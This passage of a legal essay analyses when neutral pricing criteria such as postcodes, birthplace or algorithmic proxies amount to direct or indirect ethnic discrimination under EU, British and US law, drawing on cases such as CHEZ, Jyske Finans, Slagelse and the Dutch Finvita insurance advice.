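A seller can use addresses to single out an area because of who lives there, even though an address, like an income, is neutral on paper. The leading case, *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), concerned electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In other districts, the supplier CHEZ put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, where customers could read them. In Gizdova mahala, where most residents were Roma, it put them on poles six or seven metres high. The company said this was because of tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who was not Roma, ran a grocery shop in the district. She could not check her consumption and believed that her bills were too high.

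The Court held that a shopkeeper whose meter was placed out of reach because her neighbours were Roma could rely on the directive. The directive protects anyone who suffers worse treatment on the ground of ethnic origin, even if that origin is not their own.

CHEZ had discriminated directly if it introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents, even though other people lived there too. The Court left that finding to the Bulgarian court but listed several facts suggesting direct discrimination. According to the Bulgarian equality commission, CHEZ had said in other cases that mainly Roma people were responsible for the tampering. The company used the high meters only in districts known to be largely Roma. It offered no evidence of the damage, which it considered common knowledge. It had also imposed the meters for years on everyone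 in the district, including people who had never tampered with the supply. If its reasons were unrelated to ethnicity, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, because it burdened far more Roma than others.

By this test, two insurers with identical tariffs can be in different legal positions. Suppose one raised its price in North, the poorer postcode of the invented town, because claims there were higher, and the other because its managers assumed that minority drivers were careless. Only the second has discriminated directly. A claimant would need evidence of that assumption, such as an internal email. The postcode itself is weak evidence of it because the minority makes up only 30% of households in North, whereas most people in Gizdova mahala were Roma.

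Under *CHEZ*, majority households in North, which pay the same €600, can also complain if the tariff discriminates against the minority and they suffer the same disadvantage. A poor customer from the majority may therefore get some protection. Parliament added a similar rule to Britain's Equality Act from January 2024, for people who lack the protected characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it.

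### Country of birth

Two years after *CHEZ*, the Court took a much narrower view in *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017). Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for a car loan with his Danish-born partner. Both sent their driving licences as proof of identity. The lender, Jyske Finans, then asked only Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit. Its procedures required this of anyone whose licence showed a place of birth outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, and it cited anti-money-laundering rules as the reason. The Danish equality board found indirect discrimination and awarded him compensation.

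The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, "some objective and others subjective", so country of birth alone cannot support a general presumption that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group. It added that a country cannot be presumed to have a single ethnic origin. This part of the reasoning is fairly easy to accept, since the child of two Danish diplomats might be born in Nairobi, and Bosnia has several ethnic groups.

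The Court's reasoning on indirect discrimination is harder to defend. It required a disadvantage for a particular ethnic group, not for people of foreign origin in general. Huskic's side could argue that a rule about people born outside Europe obviously falls mostly on ethnic minorities.

Critics objected to this narrow reading, including the legal scholar Shreya Atrey in *Race Discrimination in EU Law after Jyske Finans* (2018). One problem is that the more minority groups a rule burdens, the safer it becomes for the seller. A lender that demanded extra papers only from people born in Bosnia would have faced a greater legal risk than one that demanded them from people born in any of about 160 countries. The concept of indirect discrimination also exists to cover criteria that match a group imperfectly, so an imperfect match is no reason to reject a claim.

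The Racial Equality Directive does not cover nationality, although other EU rules limit how far a seller can treat citizens of one member state worse than those of another. In Britain, the Equality Act defines race to include nationality and national origins, so an insurer that charged Polish citizens more would discriminate directly. In the EU, a claimant challenging the same practice would have to rely on a law other than the directive or show that nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin.

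### Migration background

In *Slagelse* (C-417/23), decided on 18 December 2025, the Court considered a criterion that combined birthplace, parentage and nationality. The case is about public housing, but the directive also covers other goods and services, and a seller could sort its customers in much the same way.

Denmark's Law on Public Housing identifies neighbourhoods that do badly on unemployment, crime, education or average income. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of the residents for five years, the neighbourhood becomes a "transformation area", formerly a "hard ghetto area". Its landlord must then adopt a plan to reduce the share of public family housing by 2030, which can mean ending people's leases. This duty does not apply to a neighbourhood that does just as badly on those measures but where such residents make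 up half or less.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a summary of the judgment, an immigrant under the Danish definition is someone born abroad without a parent who was both born in Denmark and a Danish national. A descendant is someone born in Denmark without such a parent. Descendants also include people whose parents were both born in Denmark and became Danish nationals, if both parents have kept a foreign nationality. Some grandchildren of immigrants therefore remain in this category, whereas the Dutch definition would exclude them. "Western" covers the EU, the United Kingdom, a few other European states, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Japan.

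Tenants in Slagelse challenged the termination of their leases, and tenants in Copenhagen challenged the ministerial approval of the plan for their neighbourhood (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Denmark's Eastern High Court heard both disputes and asked whether "non-Western" was a distinction by ethnic origin, and whether the law discriminated directly or indirectly.

As in *Jyske Finans*, the Court described ethnic origin as a set of factors, this time naming nationality, religion, language, cultural and traditional origin, and background. It also repeated that neither nationality nor the country of birth of a person or their parents is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But the Court added that a general criterion can cover several ethnic origins and still have a direct or inseparable link with ethnic origin, so a seller cannot make a category neutral simply by making it broad. The documents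 that the legislators prepared while drafting the law can help to show such a link.

To decide whether the tenants were treated worse, the Court compared residents of transformation areas with residents of areas that had a similar socioeconomic situation but a share of non-Western residents below the threshold. Those in transformation areas appeared to run a greater risk of losing their homes. Offensive or stigmatising labels could also count as worse treatment. By comparing only poor areas, the Court ruled out poverty as the explanation for the greater risk. The equivalent in insurance would be a comparison of two postcodes with the same incomes and claims, where the one with more minority residents has the higher premium.

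The Court also relaxed the test for indirect discrimination from its 2017 judgment in *Jyske Finans*. A rule can now be indirectly discriminatory even if it disadvantages people of more than one ethnic origin, so a surcharge for customers born outside Europe is more open to challenge than it seemed in 2017.

The Court of Justice left the decisive findings to the Danish court, which had to establish whether the criterion was truly based on the ethnic origin of most residents in transformation areas and whether those residents fared worse as a result. If it found no direct discrimination, it had to look for indirect discrimination and, if it found any, examine whether the government's aim of social cohesion and integration justified it. The Court of Justice asked in particular whether Denmark pursued that aim consistently, given that equally disadvantaged areas with fewer non-Western residents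 did not have to adopt a plan. The Danish court also had to take account of the tenants' right to respect for their homes.

### How lawyers and the Danish courts have read the ruling

Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, had taken a firmer line. According to *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, a commentary on the judgment, Ćapeta considered the distinction between Western and non-Western people unquestionably ethnic, although the non-Western group covers more than a hundred nationalities. On this view, it did not matter that a Somali and a Vietnamese tenant do not share an ethnic origin, because the law treats both as outsiders for the same reason.

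Some lawyers thought the Court should have gone as far. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026) criticized the judgment within three weeks of its release, and the UCLouvain case note *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU* raises the question of whether the Court missed an opportunity to fight ethnic discrimination. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which supported the Copenhagen tenants, was more confident about the outcome and urged Denmark to repeal the law before it lost in its own courts.

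Denmark has since won the most important domestic case so far. The Supreme Court had suspended its pending cases in December 2022 to wait for the EU Court of Justice's answer, as the Eastern High Court (2023) noted when it sent its questions to that court. On 23 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tenants of Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, who had alleged ethnic discrimination and lost in the Eastern High Court in 2022. B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the landlord, Boliggården, gave notice to the tenants of seven stairwells in January 2020, as part of a plan to get the estate off the government's ghetto list.

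Højesteret's notice *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026) reports that the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnicity. The passage B.T. quotes from the court's summary is narrower on indirect discrimination, stating only that nothing in the case gave grounds for finding these particular terminations indirectly discriminatory. That leaves open whether another group of tenants could succeed with better evidence.

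Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*, quotes Peter Iversen, a spokesperson for the tenants' movement of that name, which opposes the law. Iversen accuses the Supreme Court of failing as the highest guarantor of legal certainty, and is puzzled that the judges stressed the landlord's lack of information about nationality. That lack of information may matter for how Boliggården chose the stairwells, but it cannot determine whether the law's criterion is ethnic, because under *CHEZ* a measure aimed at a district can be direct discrimination even if nobody records the residents' ethnicity.

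The Slagelse and Copenhagen cases appear to still be before the Eastern High Court. Their facts differ somewhat, since Larsen describes the Helsingør landlord as acting to avoid the strictest ghetto list, whereas the estates in Slagelse and Copenhagen were already transformation areas. But the criterion is the same, and because the Supreme Court has declined to call it ethnic, a lower court will find it difficult to do so.

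This gives private sellers outside Denmark little assurance, because the Court of Justice's interpretation applies throughout the EU, and a court in another country could apply it to a "non-Western" surcharge and reach the opposite result.

### When is a proxy so close to ethnicity that its use is direct discrimination?

An insurer that lets an algorithm choose its rating factors may never have thought about ethnicity, so a search for ethnic reasons of the kind in *CHEZ* would find nothing. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that using an algorithm can still be direct discrimination. European law does not require intent. A decision can be directly discriminatory because of someone's conscious or unconscious thinking, or because it relies on a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. For example,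 an employer who rejects an applicant for being pregnant discriminates by sex, whatever the motive.

The British case *James v Eastleigh* (1990) applied this idea to a price. A council let people swim free at its pool once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. The council's rule did not mention sex, but it relied on a pension age that differed by sex, and the judges found direct discrimination.

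Weerts and colleagues, including all three who wrote the 2023 article, turned the argument into a framework with two conditions. The criterion must be inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, which they call proxy capacity. The model's use of the criterion must also significantly influence the worse outcome.

It is uncertain how closely a criterion must match a protected characteristic for its use to count as direct discrimination. British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though not everyone with the characteristic must be disadvantaged. The Court of Justice has been somewhat less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it held that an employer's ban on conspicuous, large-sized signs of belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban also applies to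 large political badges. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that a statistical association is not enough. The person must be able to argue that the criterion would not have applied to them but for the protected characteristic. For example, where women reach pension age earlier, a man of 62 who is disadvantaged for being below pension age can argue that he would already have reached it had he been a woman.

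Few variables that insurers use would pass this test for ethnicity. In the worked example, 80 of the 240 customers who used the messaging app belonged to the majority, so a surcharge for users would fail the British test. It would probably fail the looser test too, since people of any ethnic origin can install an app.

Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. All 23 people from Laos were in the category "Asian or Pacific Islander", but the researchers doubted that a court would accept country of origin as an inextricable proxy for race, partly because the group was so small and partly because of *Jyske Finans*. The label "husband", by contrast, applied to 19,715 men and one woman, and is linked to sex by definition.

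The argument is stronger for combinations of variables. If a school once admitted only boys, attendance alone may reveal nothing about a person's sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age identifies men. Such combinations could matter for ethnicity after *Slagelse*, because the Court defines ethnic origin as a set of factors such as language, religion, nationality and background. Each factor is insufficient alone, but a model that combines a customer's language setting, place of birth and purchases for religious holidays includes several of them. It is unclear how many factors a court would accept together as a single proxy.

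The main objection to the argument is that it could leave no room for indirect discrimination. In large datasets, a model's variables often jointly predict ethnicity. If that were enough to establish direct discrimination, an insurer could not defend the variables even if they also measured real differences in risk. Weerts and colleagues accept that proxies with only a weak causal link to the protected characteristic, or a merely statistical one, generally remain a matter of indirect discrimination, which the insurer may try to justify.

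The but-for test is also open to criticism, because some philosophers and social scientists doubt that one can meaningfully ask what a person would have been like with a different ethnicity and everything else unchanged, since language, upbringing and neighbourhood are part of ethnicity. The pension age caused no such difficulty because Parliament had written the difference between men and women into law, but correlations that arise from migration and segregation are less sharply defined. The reply's reading of current law therefore seems better for most postcodes, credit scores and shopping habits.

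An insurer that studies its model may still lose the benefit of that reading. The test in *CHEZ* covers a practice that a company introduces or keeps for ethnic reasons. Suppose an audit shows that the app predicts claims only because it identifies minority customers, and the insurer keeps the surcharge for that reason. A claimant could then allege direct discrimination without proving an inextricable link, because the insurer's reason relates to ethnic origin.

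## What must be proved in Europe, and when may a seller justify the price?

The online bookshop whose location-based prices are 20% higher in mainly Roma streets has not discriminated directly if its only reason is that people there keep buying. But it may have discriminated indirectly under Article 2(2)(b) of the Racial Equality Directive. A customer who sues must show that an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The shop can then argue that the rule is objectively justified.

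Zuiderveen Borgesius tests the directive on this hypothetical shop and assumes that postage and tax do not explain its prices. Pricing by location is neutral on its face, so the dispute is about whether it disadvantages an ethnic group and whether the seller can justify it.

### How large a disadvantage, and compared with whom?

In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters, the Court of Justice held that a disadvantage need not be serious or obvious to count. Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore readily finds one here. But the 20% is a price difference between streets, while the directive compares ethnic groups. Suppose a book costs €12 in the mainly Roma streets and €10 elsewhere, and 60% of Roma customers live in those streets but only 1% of other customers do. Roma customers then pay €11.20 on average and the others €10.02, a gap of about 12%. If only 10% of Roma customers lived there, the gap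 would be less than 2%, even with each street's price unchanged.

The comparison should include everyone subject to the tariff. In the invented town, a claimant who looked only at North would find no disadvantage, because all households there pay €600. Across the whole town, 60% of minority households pay the higher price, compared with 35% of majority households.

EU law sets no minimum gap between groups. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in Britain met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court doubted that this difference was large enough, but said a smaller one could count if it persisted for a long time. *CHEZ* appears more favourable to claimants, though the Court did not have to decide how small a price difference could be. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) treats the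 size of disparity that amounts to discrimination as an open question.

A court will also want to know whether the gap could be due to chance. Suppose the two groups were equally likely to pay the higher price, and a claimant compared ten households from each. In about a quarter of such comparisons, the number paying the higher price would differ by three or more. With 100 households from each group, a difference of 25 or more would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. A few neighbours comparing their bills will therefore seldom have enough evidence.

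### Who has to prove what?

Under Article 8 of the directive, the customer must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the seller, who must prove that there was none. This shift gives customers only limited help, because they need evidence of the group's disadvantage before it occurs.

The Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case. The employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less, and their average pay was 6.85% below men's. The Court held that in such a case the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. A customer could argue that the same rule should apply to an opaque pricing algorithm. But a shop's customers lack the evidence the women in *Danfoss* had, because they do not know the average price each group pays.

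A seller cannot defend itself by proving that it meant no harm, because indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effect. Intent can still affect the remedy. If a British court finds that a seller discriminated indirectly without intending to, it must consider other remedies, such as a declaration, before it awards damages.

### Why a customer who sees one price can rarely sue

A Roma customer who sees only the €12 price has no evidence of what Roma customers pay in general. The €2 loss is also too small to justify hiring a statistician.

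Data protection law can fill part of this gap. *Data Protection and Discrimination in the Age of Pricing Algorithms* (Drechsler and Benito Sánchez, 2018) points out that pricing algorithms usually process personal data, such as a customer's location or device, so the rules on transparency apply. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach such a result. An explanation might show that the postcode raised the price, but it would not show what other ethnic groups pay.

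An equality body, the public anti-discrimination agency that each member state must have, is better placed to collect many prices. A 2024 directive required member states to give these bodies, by June 2026, powers to investigate and to act in court. The bodies still need a way to tell which customers belong to which group.

### Britain: section 19 and *Essop*

Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, a claimant must show that the seller applies, or would apply, the same rule to people who do not share the claimant's characteristic. The claimant must also show that the rule puts their group at a particular disadvantage and puts them at that disadvantage too. The seller then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A minority household in South pays the lower price, so it could not normally claim over the town's tariff.

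In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a rule causes their group's disadvantage, but need not explain why it does. Civil servants had to pass a skills test to become eligible for promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and the likelihood of this arising by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew the reason, and the Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's requirement that the claimants find it.

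A claimant challenging a price therefore does not have to separate the composition effect from the proxy effect. In the worked example with 1,000 insurance customers, the claimant could rely on the whole €33.75 gap between the ethnic groups. The insurer could not defeat the claim at this stage by showing that most of the gap comes from income. It could use that evidence only to justify the tariff.

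The same judgment covered a second case, *Naeem*. The prison service paid chaplains more for longer service but had employed no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002, so Muslim chaplains earned less on average. The Supreme Court held that this put them at a particular disadvantage, even though the reason was their later start and not anything about their religion. The claim still failed, because the employment tribunal had found the pay scale justified while the service moved to a shorter one. A lender that charges more for a short credit record could face a similar claim from recent immigrants, and would need a similar defence.

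### Is profit a legitimate aim?

The bookshop charges more in some places because it earns more that way. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, in favour of accepting this aim, that making a profit is lawful and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice relied on that freedom in *Achbita* (2017), after a company had dismissed a receptionist for wearing an Islamic headscarf. The Court accepted the company's wish to present a neutral image to customers as a legitimate aim.

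One argument against accepting profit as an aim is that the Court has not expressly approved it, and the aims it has approved, such as preventing fraud, are more specific. The Court has also held that a member state cannot justify discrimination by budgetary considerations alone. British courts similarly hold that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by the wish to save money, but the Court of Appeal accepted in *Heskett* (2020) that an employer's need to live within its means can be enough.

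In *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, lecture slides for a course on EU anti-discrimination law, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) expects that a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim. That seems right. If the aim is simply more profit, almost any profitable surcharge is an appropriate means, and a seller can easily call it necessary. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether the harm to Roma customers is out of proportion to the shop's gain.

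The slides contrast supermarket prices with the price of caviar, and a 25% difference with a 1% difference. A seller's market power matters too, because a monopoly's customers cannot go elsewhere. The bookshop's 20% difference is large by these criteria, but books are not a staple food and most people can buy them from another shop, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

### Is covering risk a better justification?

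Zuiderveen Borgesius's analysis of the bookshop leaves out risk-based pricing. Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes (2024) address it for insurance in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*. They observe that judges seem to accept many aims as legitimate, so an insurer is more likely to have trouble showing that its rule is appropriate and necessary. It must choose the least intrusive form of differentiation and avoid disproportionate harm to protected groups.

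Insurers have a stronger case than the bookshop because removing a surcharge that reflects higher claims would raise other customers' prices. The town's car insurance costs €600 in North and €400 in South. If claims are €200 higher in North, an insurer that wants the same revenue from a single price must charge everyone €480. The 6,000 households in South then pay €80 more each, and a competitor can win them by offering €400. If claims are the same in both postcodes and the surcharge is all profit, the insurer can charge €400 everywhere. It loses €800,000 a year, but no household pays more.

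This comparison is somewhat harsh on willingness-to-pay pricing. A seller with large fixed costs may need high margins from some customers to offer low prices to others, who may be poor. A seller who makes that argument should be able to show who gets the low prices. The bookshop would have to explain why Roma customers should pay for other people's discounts.

An insurer that defends a higher price by citing risk also needs evidence of the higher cost. CHEZ damaged its own case by treating the tampering it alleged as common knowledge. The evidence must also support the size of the surcharge, so claims that are €50 higher do not justify charging €200 more.

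Van Bekkum and colleagues consider a premium based on how someone drives relatively easy to justify, even if it affects one ethnic group more. Driving style often causes accidents directly, and drivers can change it. Other variables neither cause accidents directly nor are easy for drivers to change. For example, a Dutch consumer organisation found in 2022 that some car insurers charged more if a customer's house number included a letter, such as 11B. If such a rule disadvantaged an ethnic group, an insurer that could show only a correlation would find it harder to convince a court that the rule was justified, though the law does not clearly require proof of a cause.

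### A life insurance price that passed the test

The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, examined a real price of this kind in *Advies aan Dazure B.V. over premiedifferentiatie op basis van postcode* (2014). Dazure had developed Finvita, a life insurance policy sold only online. The policy paid out if the customer died within a fixed term, often to cover a mortgage. Dazure charged more when the average household income in the customer's postcode was lower, because people with lower incomes tend to die younger. It asked for the advice after members of parliament questioned the pricing.

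The table shows the monthly premium for a 40-year-old non-smoker insuring €100,000 for 25 years, and the share of each population group living in each class of postcode. "Non-Western" is a category of migration background from Dutch official statistics.

| Average income in postcode | Monthly premium | Non-Western residents | All other residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €19.40 | 2% | 1% |
| Lower middle | €17.67 | 24% | 10% |
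| Middle | €15.91 | 22% | 31% |
| Upper middle | €14.75 | 22% | 38% |
| Highest | €13.58 | 9% | 20% |

The College found an indirect distinction by ethnic origin because non-Western residents more often lived where premiums were high. It measured the disadvantage by the largest difference in premiums, between €19.40 and €13.58, and put it at about 30%. The highest premium is in fact 43% above the lowest; 30% is the difference as a share of the highest.

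The average gap is much smaller. It cannot be calculated exactly because the percentages for non-Western residents add up to only 79%. If the missing residents are distributed like the rest, and customers are distributed like residents, non-Western customers would pay about €15.94 a month and others about €15.21, a difference of about 5%. A court could therefore describe the same tariff as a 5% or a 43% disadvantage, depending on whether it compared group averages or the two extreme postcodes.

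The College accepted the aim of offering the lowest possible premium for each postcode category with little paperwork. It consulted an actuary and a health economist, who confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well, though they did not think income itself makes people live longer. Much of the link arises because people in poor health stop working early, lose income and also die early. The College considered a good predictor sufficient and did not require a causal link.

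It also found the premium differences reasonable given the differences in life expectancy. A 40-year-old man in the lowest income group could expect to live another 36.2 years, against 43.4 in the highest. Two mismatches weaken this evidence. The life expectancy figures group people by their own household's income, while Dazure grouped them by the average income in their postcode. And a 25-year policy sold to a 40-year-old pays out only if he dies before 65, and life expectancy does not show how likely that is. Dazure stated that the true difference in risk was larger than the difference in premiums, but gave the College no evidence for this.

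The College found that Dutch law does not protect income, which is the reason Van Bekkum and colleagues give for the outcome, but it also found that the ethnic effect was justified. Without that justification, its advice would have gone against Dazure.

### Could a milder rule have done the job?

A price is not necessary if the seller could achieve its aim with a rule that burdens the group less. The College considered several alternatives to the postcode. It rejected asking customers for their own income because this would have meant more paperwork and non-Western customers would still have paid more on average. The experts thought education was a better predictor than income, but the College also rejected education because 24% of non-Western residents had completed higher education, compared with 32% of native Dutch people.

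Those figures show that pricing by education would also have burdened the minority, but not whether the burden would have been as large. In the minority, 76% had no higher education, compared with 68% in the other group, a difference of 8 percentage points. The shares living in the two most expensive postcode classes were 26% and 11%, a difference of 15 points. Education may well have been the milder rule, but the categories are too different for a firm conclusion. A proper test would have compared each group's average premium under both rules.

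The College could still have preferred the postcode because it was easier to use, since avoiding paperwork was part of Dazure's aim. Much therefore depends on how a seller describes its aim. "Covering the risk of early death" allows alternatives that require a few more questions, but adding "with as few clicks as possible" rules most of them out. To test necessity seriously, a judge has to ask how much the convenience is worth.

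Competitors' prices also matter. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, a shop will find it harder to call its price differences necessary if its competitors do without them. In Overvecht, a poorer district of Utrecht, Finvita charged €16.00 a month for the same kind of policy. Fifteen other providers were cheaper, the cheapest at €13.52. In nearby and richer Tuindorp, Finvita was the best offer at €12.33. The College concluded that Dazure was aiming at well-off customers, which it was free to do. The cheaper offers also limited the harm, at least for customers who compared prices.

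Proxy effects make necessity harder to judge. In the worked example, proxying accounts for €12.50 of the €112.50 surcharge on low-income customers. A claimant could argue that €100 is enough to reflect income. The insurer could reply that without the extra €12.50, its prices would predict insurance claims slightly less accurately. European courts do not appear to have decided who is right.

Asking customers where they park would remove the proxy effect but widen the gap between the ethnic groups to €90. The larger gap would probably be easier to justify, because each part of it would reflect a recorded risk. A claimant who demands better risk data may therefore strengthen the seller's defence and end up paying more.

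### British insurance exceptions and the Consumer Duty

The Equality Act lets British insurers use age and disability directly if they rely on relevant information from a source that it is reasonable to trust. The only such exception for race is a transitional rule for policies that began before the Act took effect in October 2010 and have not been renewed or reviewed since. Even with perfect data on claims by ethnic group, an insurer could not use ethnicity to set the premium for a new policy. If it uses a postcode or a credit score, it has to rely on the ordinary justification in section 19.

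Financial firms in Britain also have duties that apply even when no customer sues. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers of products on sale. Firms must monitor those outcomes and identify whether any group of customers does worse than another. The FCA expects an insurer that discovers a group is getting poor value to find out why and act on it.

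Under the Duty, unlike under section 19, the FCA can intervene without a claimant who has proved a disadvantage, so it could in principle find a price gap that no customer can see. But the Duty does not require equal average prices or itself oblige firms to record ethnicity. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty alone, as they can under section 19, though they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

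The FCA has restricted price differences based on margins more strictly than those based on risk. Since January 2022, home and motor insurers may not charge renewing customers more than equivalent new customers. Insurers had been raising prices for people who seldom switched, which is willingness-to-pay pricing. They may still raise a renewal price if the expected cost of claims has gone up.

### How few decisions there are

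European decisions on whether an actual price discriminates indirectly by ethnicity are very rare. The Finvita advice is not binding and predates *CHEZ*. The seller itself started the procedure, with no customer as the opposing party. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on such a price, and no reported British judgment seems to apply section 19 to an insurance premium because of its effect on an ethnic group.

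The best-known decision on a credit score comes from Finland and concerns a refusal. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi turned down a man in his thirties who tried to buy building materials online on credit. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no record of missed payments and that the lender did not look at his income. His score depended on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

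Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in March 2018 and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea Ekonomi did not appeal. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds combined. The case therefore offers little guidance on how to justify a neutral variable. The ruling also protected a Finnish-speaking man, a member of the country's linguistic majority.

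The tribunal nevertheless treated statistics quite differently from the Dutch College. It objected that the lender had judged the man by groups he belonged to without assessing his own finances, and it did not accept that anyone's ability to repay could be deduced from where they live. The College accepted a postcode average in place of the customer's own income. The products may explain part of the difference, since insurance pools risks across groups, while a lender can check an applicant's income and debts.

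In 2006 the College's predecessor found that Dutch mortgage lenders were refusing applicants in certain postcodes whatever their personal finances, and concluded that this was indirect discrimination by origin. When the College approved Finvita's prices in 2014, it stressed that Dazure charged people in poor postcodes more but did not turn them away. However, a price so high that nobody in the area will pay it has much the same effect as a refusal.

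## How does United States law treat the same price?

One EU directive covers the online bookshop, the bank and the insurer, but the United States has no equivalent for prices in general. To challenge a neutral rule that makes them pay more, US customers need a statute that covers the product and forbids unequal effects as well as intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act does this for housing. It is now disputed whether the main credit statute does the same for credit, and most other prices fall outside such laws. Since April 2025 the federal government has been giving up enforcement based on effects, while several states have kept or extended theirs.

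### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate impact comes from employment law. The electricity company Duke Power ran a plant in North Carolina where Black employees could work only in the lowest-paid department. When that became illegal in 1965, the company let them move up only if they had a high-school diploma or passed two aptitude tests. Statewide, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined before the company required a diploma did their jobs well without one.

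In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a neutral requirement can violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. An employer could keep a requirement that disadvantaged Black workers more than others only if it was a business necessity, meaning it was related to job performance. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that employees can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the Act in 1991.

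The same steps apply to prices where a statute covers them. Suppose a mortgage lender in the invented town charges borrowers in North €200 a year more than borrowers in South. A minority borrower must first show that this rule causes a disparity, for example because 60% of minority borrowers pay the surcharge and only 35% of other borrowers do. The lender must then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as covering higher losses in North. If the lender shows this, the borrower must prove that a less discriminatory rule would meet the same need, perhaps one based on the size of each loan relative to the home's value.

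In Europe, the seller has to show that no milder rule would work, whereas an American borrower has to find a milder rule and prove that it works, usually without the lender's data. In the Finvita life insurance case, it was impossible to tell from the figures whether education would have been a milder criterion than the postcode. That doubt should count against the seller under European law, but it would count against the customer under American law.

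In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to extend disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act. An advocacy group had sued a Texas housing agency for giving too many tax credits to housing in mostly minority inner-city areas and too few to mostly white suburbs. The Court relied partly on the Act's wording, which forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. According to Calkins and Walz in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, the Court also reasoned that claims based on effects can expose prejudice that is hard to prove directly.

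The judgment also made such claims harder to win. The claimant must identify a policy and show that it caused the disparity, rather than rely on statistics alone. The advocacy group could not do so when the case went back to the trial court, which dismissed its claim in 2016. A borrower who can point to a written postcode surcharge is in a better position than one who knows only that an algorithm charges minority borrowers more on average.

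### Coverage depends on the product

Besides rents and house prices, the Fair Housing Act covers loans for buying or improving a home and loans secured by one, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has also applied the Act to home insurance, over the insurance industry's objections.

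The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all consumer and business credit and forbids discrimination in any aspect of a transaction, including the interest rate. The characteristics it protects include race, national origin, sex and income from public assistance. A lender therefore breaks the law if it charges an applicant more simply because their income comes from welfare, even if the higher price has no link to ethnicity. The public-assistance provision protects socioeconomic status only narrowly, because it does not cover poor people who receive no assistance.

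Few such rules apply to ordinary shops. The federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most retail. Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute, gives everyone the same right to make contracts and applies to almost any seller, but NCLC points out that it requires proof of intentional discrimination. The Princeton Review's location-based prices would therefore be hard to challenge under federal law if the company never intended to charge Asian customers more.

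State laws on public accommodations often cover shops, but many require proof of intent to discriminate. In *Harris v. Capital Growth* (1991), two women on low incomes challenged a landlord who accepted only tenants earning at least three times the rent. They argued that the rule excluded more women than men. California's Supreme Court held that the state's broad law on discrimination by businesses did not allow a claim based on a rule's effects alone.

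### Insurance prices have to match costs

Car insurance falls between these regimes. No federal statute lets a driver challenge a premium because of its effect on an ethnic group, and states regulate most insurance. Their laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". An insurer traditionally discriminates unfairly if it charges different prices to customers with the same expected claims and expenses, or the same price to customers whose costs clearly differ. Despite its name, this requirement has little to do with discrimination law.

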